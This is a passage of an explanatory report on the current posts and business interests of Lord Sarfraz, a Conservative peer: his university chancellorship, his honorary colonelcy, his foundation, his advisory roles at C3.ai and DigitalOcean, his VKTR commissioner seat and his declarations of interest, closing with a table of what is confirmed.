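In his December 2025 speech, he did not mention regulating AI or the fear that very capable systems could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. He also did not ask about that fear in the three committee sessions where he questioned witnesses, although it came up in all of them. He is not on UK Parliament's list of speakers for the March 2024 Lords debate on a bill to create an AI regulator.

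His silence on these subjects does not mean he opposes regulation. He may prefer to talk about what he knows from business, such as suppliers, staff and investment. In those sessions, he came closest to discussing regulation when he asked about auditing the data behind AI weapons, but he did not give his own view.

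## Which posts and business interests does he hold now?

As of December 2026, Lord Sarfraz is a Conservative peer, chancellor of the University of East London and honorary colonel of an Army Reserve signal squadron. He no longer sits on a select committee. His current business interests are less certain. He had several private companies in 2021 and later took posts with three listed technology companies, but the latest dated evidence for most of these interests is from 2025.

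### What peers have to register

The Register of Lords' Interests is the authoritative record of peers' outside interests, so Lord Sarfraz's current entry is the place to check any post that other sources leave in doubt. Peers must list anything that a reasonable member of the public might think could influence their work in Parliament, such as paid jobs, directorships, large shareholdings, some property and gifts. Parliament updates the register throughout each sitting day and at regular intervals on other days, according to UK Parliament's *Registered Interests*.

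A peer who speaks on a subject related to a registered interest must also declare that interest at the time, often by referring listeners to the register. Lord Sarfraz did this on 16 May 2022 in a speech about the car industry, an extract of which appears on Parallel Parliament. The rule also covers written questions, where a capital I in brackets marks a declared interest. Peers declared an interest on 97 written questions in 2025, according to an official answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026).

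The House of Lords' *Register of Lords' Interests* from late 2021, about a year after he joined, lists six directorships, mostly in farming and venture capital, and three other paid roles: chief executive of Better Grain Holdings, venture partner at Draper Associates and adviser to Indus Basin Holdings, an agriculture and natural resources business. He was also an unpaid director of Mineable, a battery recycling company he controlled. He still had shares in Electrum more than seven years after leaving the group.

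The entry also lists residential property in London, farmland and a house in Pakistan, and a day's target shooting with lunch. Britain's National Rifle Association gave him the shooting day as a gift when it hosted a match between the Lords and the Commons. The entry gives no salaries or share values, so it does not show how much his interests were worth.

C3.ai, DigitalOcean and VKTR are all missing from the 2021 entry. He probably took up those posts afterwards.

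### Chancellor of the University of East London

Lord Sarfraz became the university's fourth chancellor on 1 August 2025, succeeding Shabir Randeree. The university has over 40,000 students from more than 160 countries, according to the announcement he reposted on his website (Lord Sarfraz, 2025).

A British university's chancellor does not usually run it. The University of Manchester's *Chancellor* describes its chancellor as a ceremonial head and ambassador who presides at degree ceremonies but has no part in day-to-day management. Similarly, the University of East London's *Governance* explains that its vice-chancellor leads the university and reports to a board of governors.

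The university said he would be an ambassador for its students, mission and strategy. *Lord Sarfraz appointed as 4th Chancellor of University of East London* (Shah, 2025) quotes the vice-chancellor, Amanda Broderick, who linked his work on sustainability to the university's aim of reaching net zero carbon emissions by 2030. The statement also presents his career in venture capital and farming as a good fit for a university that wants to be known for getting its students into work. Universities often say such things about new chancellors, but his career does fit these aims reasonably well.

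He conferred degrees at the winter graduation ceremonies in January 2026, before his formal installation, which Lord Sarfraz (2026) reported on 11 February. Jonathan Powell, the government's national security adviser, read the citation. Lord Sarfraz had left the National Security Strategy committee that January.

### Honorary colonel of a signal squadron

The King approved his appointment to 31 Signal Squadron in September 2025. The squadron, which runs army communications, belongs to a City of London reserve regiment and supports the 3rd Division, the army's main force for large-scale fighting. In his announcement, Lord Sarfraz (2025) called the post both "Squadron Colonel" and "Honorary Colonel".

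An honorary colonel does not command troops. Scottish Legal News' *Squadron Colonel appointment for Lord Lyon* reports that when Joe Morrow, a Scottish heraldry official, took the same kind of post with a Dundee squadron, his job was to promote its work, particularly locally. Lord Sarfraz first visited his squadron on 19 November 2025, according to *Lord Aamer Sarfraz appointed Honorary Colonel in British Army* (Shah, 2025). In February 2026 he attended Defence Cyber Marvel, a multinational cyber defence exercise in Singapore, as honorary colonel.

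He had some earlier contact with the forces through the Royal Navy part of the Armed Forces Parliamentary Scheme, which lets members of Parliament spend time with service personnel.

### His foundation and charity boards

Lord Sarfraz is patron of the Lord Sarfraz Foundation, which works in rural Pakistan. Besides the riding therapy he set up before his peerage, he lists free healthcare, help for women farm workers, training for people with very small businesses, clean water points and prisoners' welfare. He does not give a budget or the number of people helped.

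Some of this sounds much like the childcare and medical treatment that his 2020 peerage citation credited to Better Grain. The foundation may have taken over those programmes, or it may run them with the company, so a tally of his charitable work could count them twice.

His unpaid board posts have changed somewhat since 2021, but three appear on both the 2021 register and the February 2025 version of his website: the international advisory board of Texas A&M University, the dean's advisory board of Boston University's Pardee School of Global Studies, and the conservation council of Panthera. He has been on the Texas A&M board since at least October 2020, when he reported speaking at one of its meetings (Lord Sarfraz, 2020).

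By February 2025 he had joined the board of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, and the advisory board of the Alternative Proteins Association, a trade body. The website no longer listed WWF Pakistan or FAIRR, an investor network concerned with the risks of livestock farming, among his roles. He has probably left both, although the website says only that his roles "include" the ones it names.

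### C3.ai and DigitalOcean

Lord Sarfraz has been an adviser to C3.ai, which sells AI software to large organisations, and DigitalOcean, which rents out computing power over the internet. Both are American companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Unlike a board member, an adviser has no vote on the company's decisions, and the role can range from making introductions to working on strategy. Neither his website nor Draper Associates explains what he did for either company or whether he was paid.

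He was advising C3.ai by April 2023. He started at DigitalOcean in 2022, according to the financial data site Zonebourse. The site is not wholly reliable. It lists 2015 as the year he left Electrum, but the prospectus his own company filed gives 2014.

His website still described both posts in the present tense in February 2025. In August 2025, the university's statement called him a senior adviser to listed companies in "enterprise AI, cloud computing, and electric vehicles", and to several technology funds. It named none of them, but the first two descriptions match C3.ai and DigitalOcean. He may well still advise both companies, but advisory posts often end without an announcement, so the lack of news about his leaving is weak evidence that he has stayed.

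### VKTR

PT VKTR Teknologi Mobilitas is an Indonesian company that makes and sells electric vehicles and trades in vehicle parts. It focuses on commercial vehicles and is part of the Bakrie Group, a family conglomerate with a long history in fossil fuels, according to *Electric Mobility Transformation in Indonesia*, from the country's association of listed companies (AEI).

Lord Sarfraz's post as a commissioner of VKTR, an Indonesian company, carries more formal responsibility than his advisory ones. Indonesian companies have a board of directors, which runs the business, and a board of commissioners, which supervises the directors and reviews the annual report before it goes to shareholders. Simply Wall St's *PT VKTR Teknologi Mobilitas Tbk* (2025), a page of market data from May 2025, lists him as having been a commissioner for 3.3 years, which puts his start in early 2022. He had therefore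 been on the board for a few months when he spoke about the car industry in May 2022 and referred the House to his registered interests.

Simply Wall St also lists him as holding 0.10% of the company's shares, then worth 3.7 billion rupiah, or about £170,000. His stake was larger than the chief executive's 0.057%, but far too small to give him control. The president commissioner is Anindya Bakrie, a member of the family that owns the group.

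VKTR's shareholders met on 16 June 2025. The *Invitation to the Shareholders* (2025) includes an item on pay for directors and commissioners but none on changing the membership of either board, so he probably remained in the post after the meeting. The university's statement six weeks later also suggests that he stayed, because it refers to electric vehicles.

The Indonesian broker KB Valbury names Lord Sarfraz among its commissioners in a list dated 19 December 2022. The list was in the company's online profile on 2 April 2026. The profile had that day's date at the top, but this does not confirm that he still held the post.

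### What he told the weapons committee

Draper Associates' profile of him mentions his posts at C3.ai, DigitalOcean and VKTR and his seat on the Lords committee on AI in weapons. A reader might wonder whether the committee knew about his posts at these companies.

The committee did know about C3.ai, because he declared that post before questioning witnesses in April 2023. The interest was relevant, since the company could gain if the Ministry of Defence bought more AI software. The Lords rules deal with such interests mainly by requiring peers to declare them. Working in the field a committee is studying does not bar a peer from sitting on it, and a committee on military AI with no members from the technology business would have found it harder to question technology companies.

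There appears to be no record of a member or witness objecting to his role.

DigitalOcean and VKTR have a much weaker connection with weapons. Lords committees also print their members' relevant interests in an appendix to each report, so his spoken declaration in April may not have been complete.

### Draper Associates and NetZeroAg

Draper Associates still has an undated page calling Lord Sarfraz a venture partner. The page lists him as a member of both the weapons committee and the national security committee. He sat on both only from June to November 2023, so the page probably dates from then. His own website still listed him at the firm in February 2025.

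His profile for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs a network for members of parliaments, puts venture capital and sustainable agriculture in his "earlier career". This suggests that he no longer works in either field, and it deserves some weight because he supplied the text himself. But the phrase is a loose one in a short biography, and it may mean only that politics now takes up more of his time.

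These biographies can go out of date. An August 2026 copy of the same profile still lists him on the national security committee, though Parliament's record shows he left seven months earlier. The OECD says members provide a biography for the last meeting they attended, and it accepts no liability for the contents. This one describes his work as trade envoy as over and his committee seat as current, so he probably wrote it between September 2024, when he rejoined the committee, and January 2026, when he left.

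Lord Sarfraz founded NetZeroAg, which was still operating in 2026, but his present role in it is unclear. In 2021 he was chief executive, a director and a shareholder of Better Grain Holdings. The university's statement in August 2025 described him only as NetZeroAg's "founder", which doesn't show whether he still runs the business or owns any of it. The OECD profile doesn't mention NetZeroAg.

In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the latest dated evidence is more than a year old or inconclusive. His current register entry should show which business posts he still holds.

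| Post | Latest useful source | Date of evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the House of Lords | UK Parliament | 2026 | Current |
| Chancellor, University of East London | Lord Sarfraz | February 2026 | Current |
| Honorary colonel, 31 Signal Squadron | Lord Sarfraz | February 2026 | Current |
| Patron, Lord Sarfraz Foundation | Shah | August 2025 | Probably current |
| University and charity boards | Lord Sarfraz | February 2025 | Unconfirmed |
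| Adviser, C3.ai | Shah, without naming it | August 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Adviser, DigitalOcean | Shah, without naming it | August 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Commissioner, VKTR | Simply Wall St | May 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Venture partner, Draper Associates | Lord Sarfraz | February 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Founder, NetZeroAg | Shah | August 2025 | Present role unconfirmed |
| National Security Strategy committee | UK Parliament | January 2026 | Ended |
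| Co-chair, parliamentary group on sovereign wealth funds | Parallel Parliament | June 2026 | Ended |
| Trade envoy to Singapore | Lord Sarfraz | February 2025 | Ended in July 2024 |
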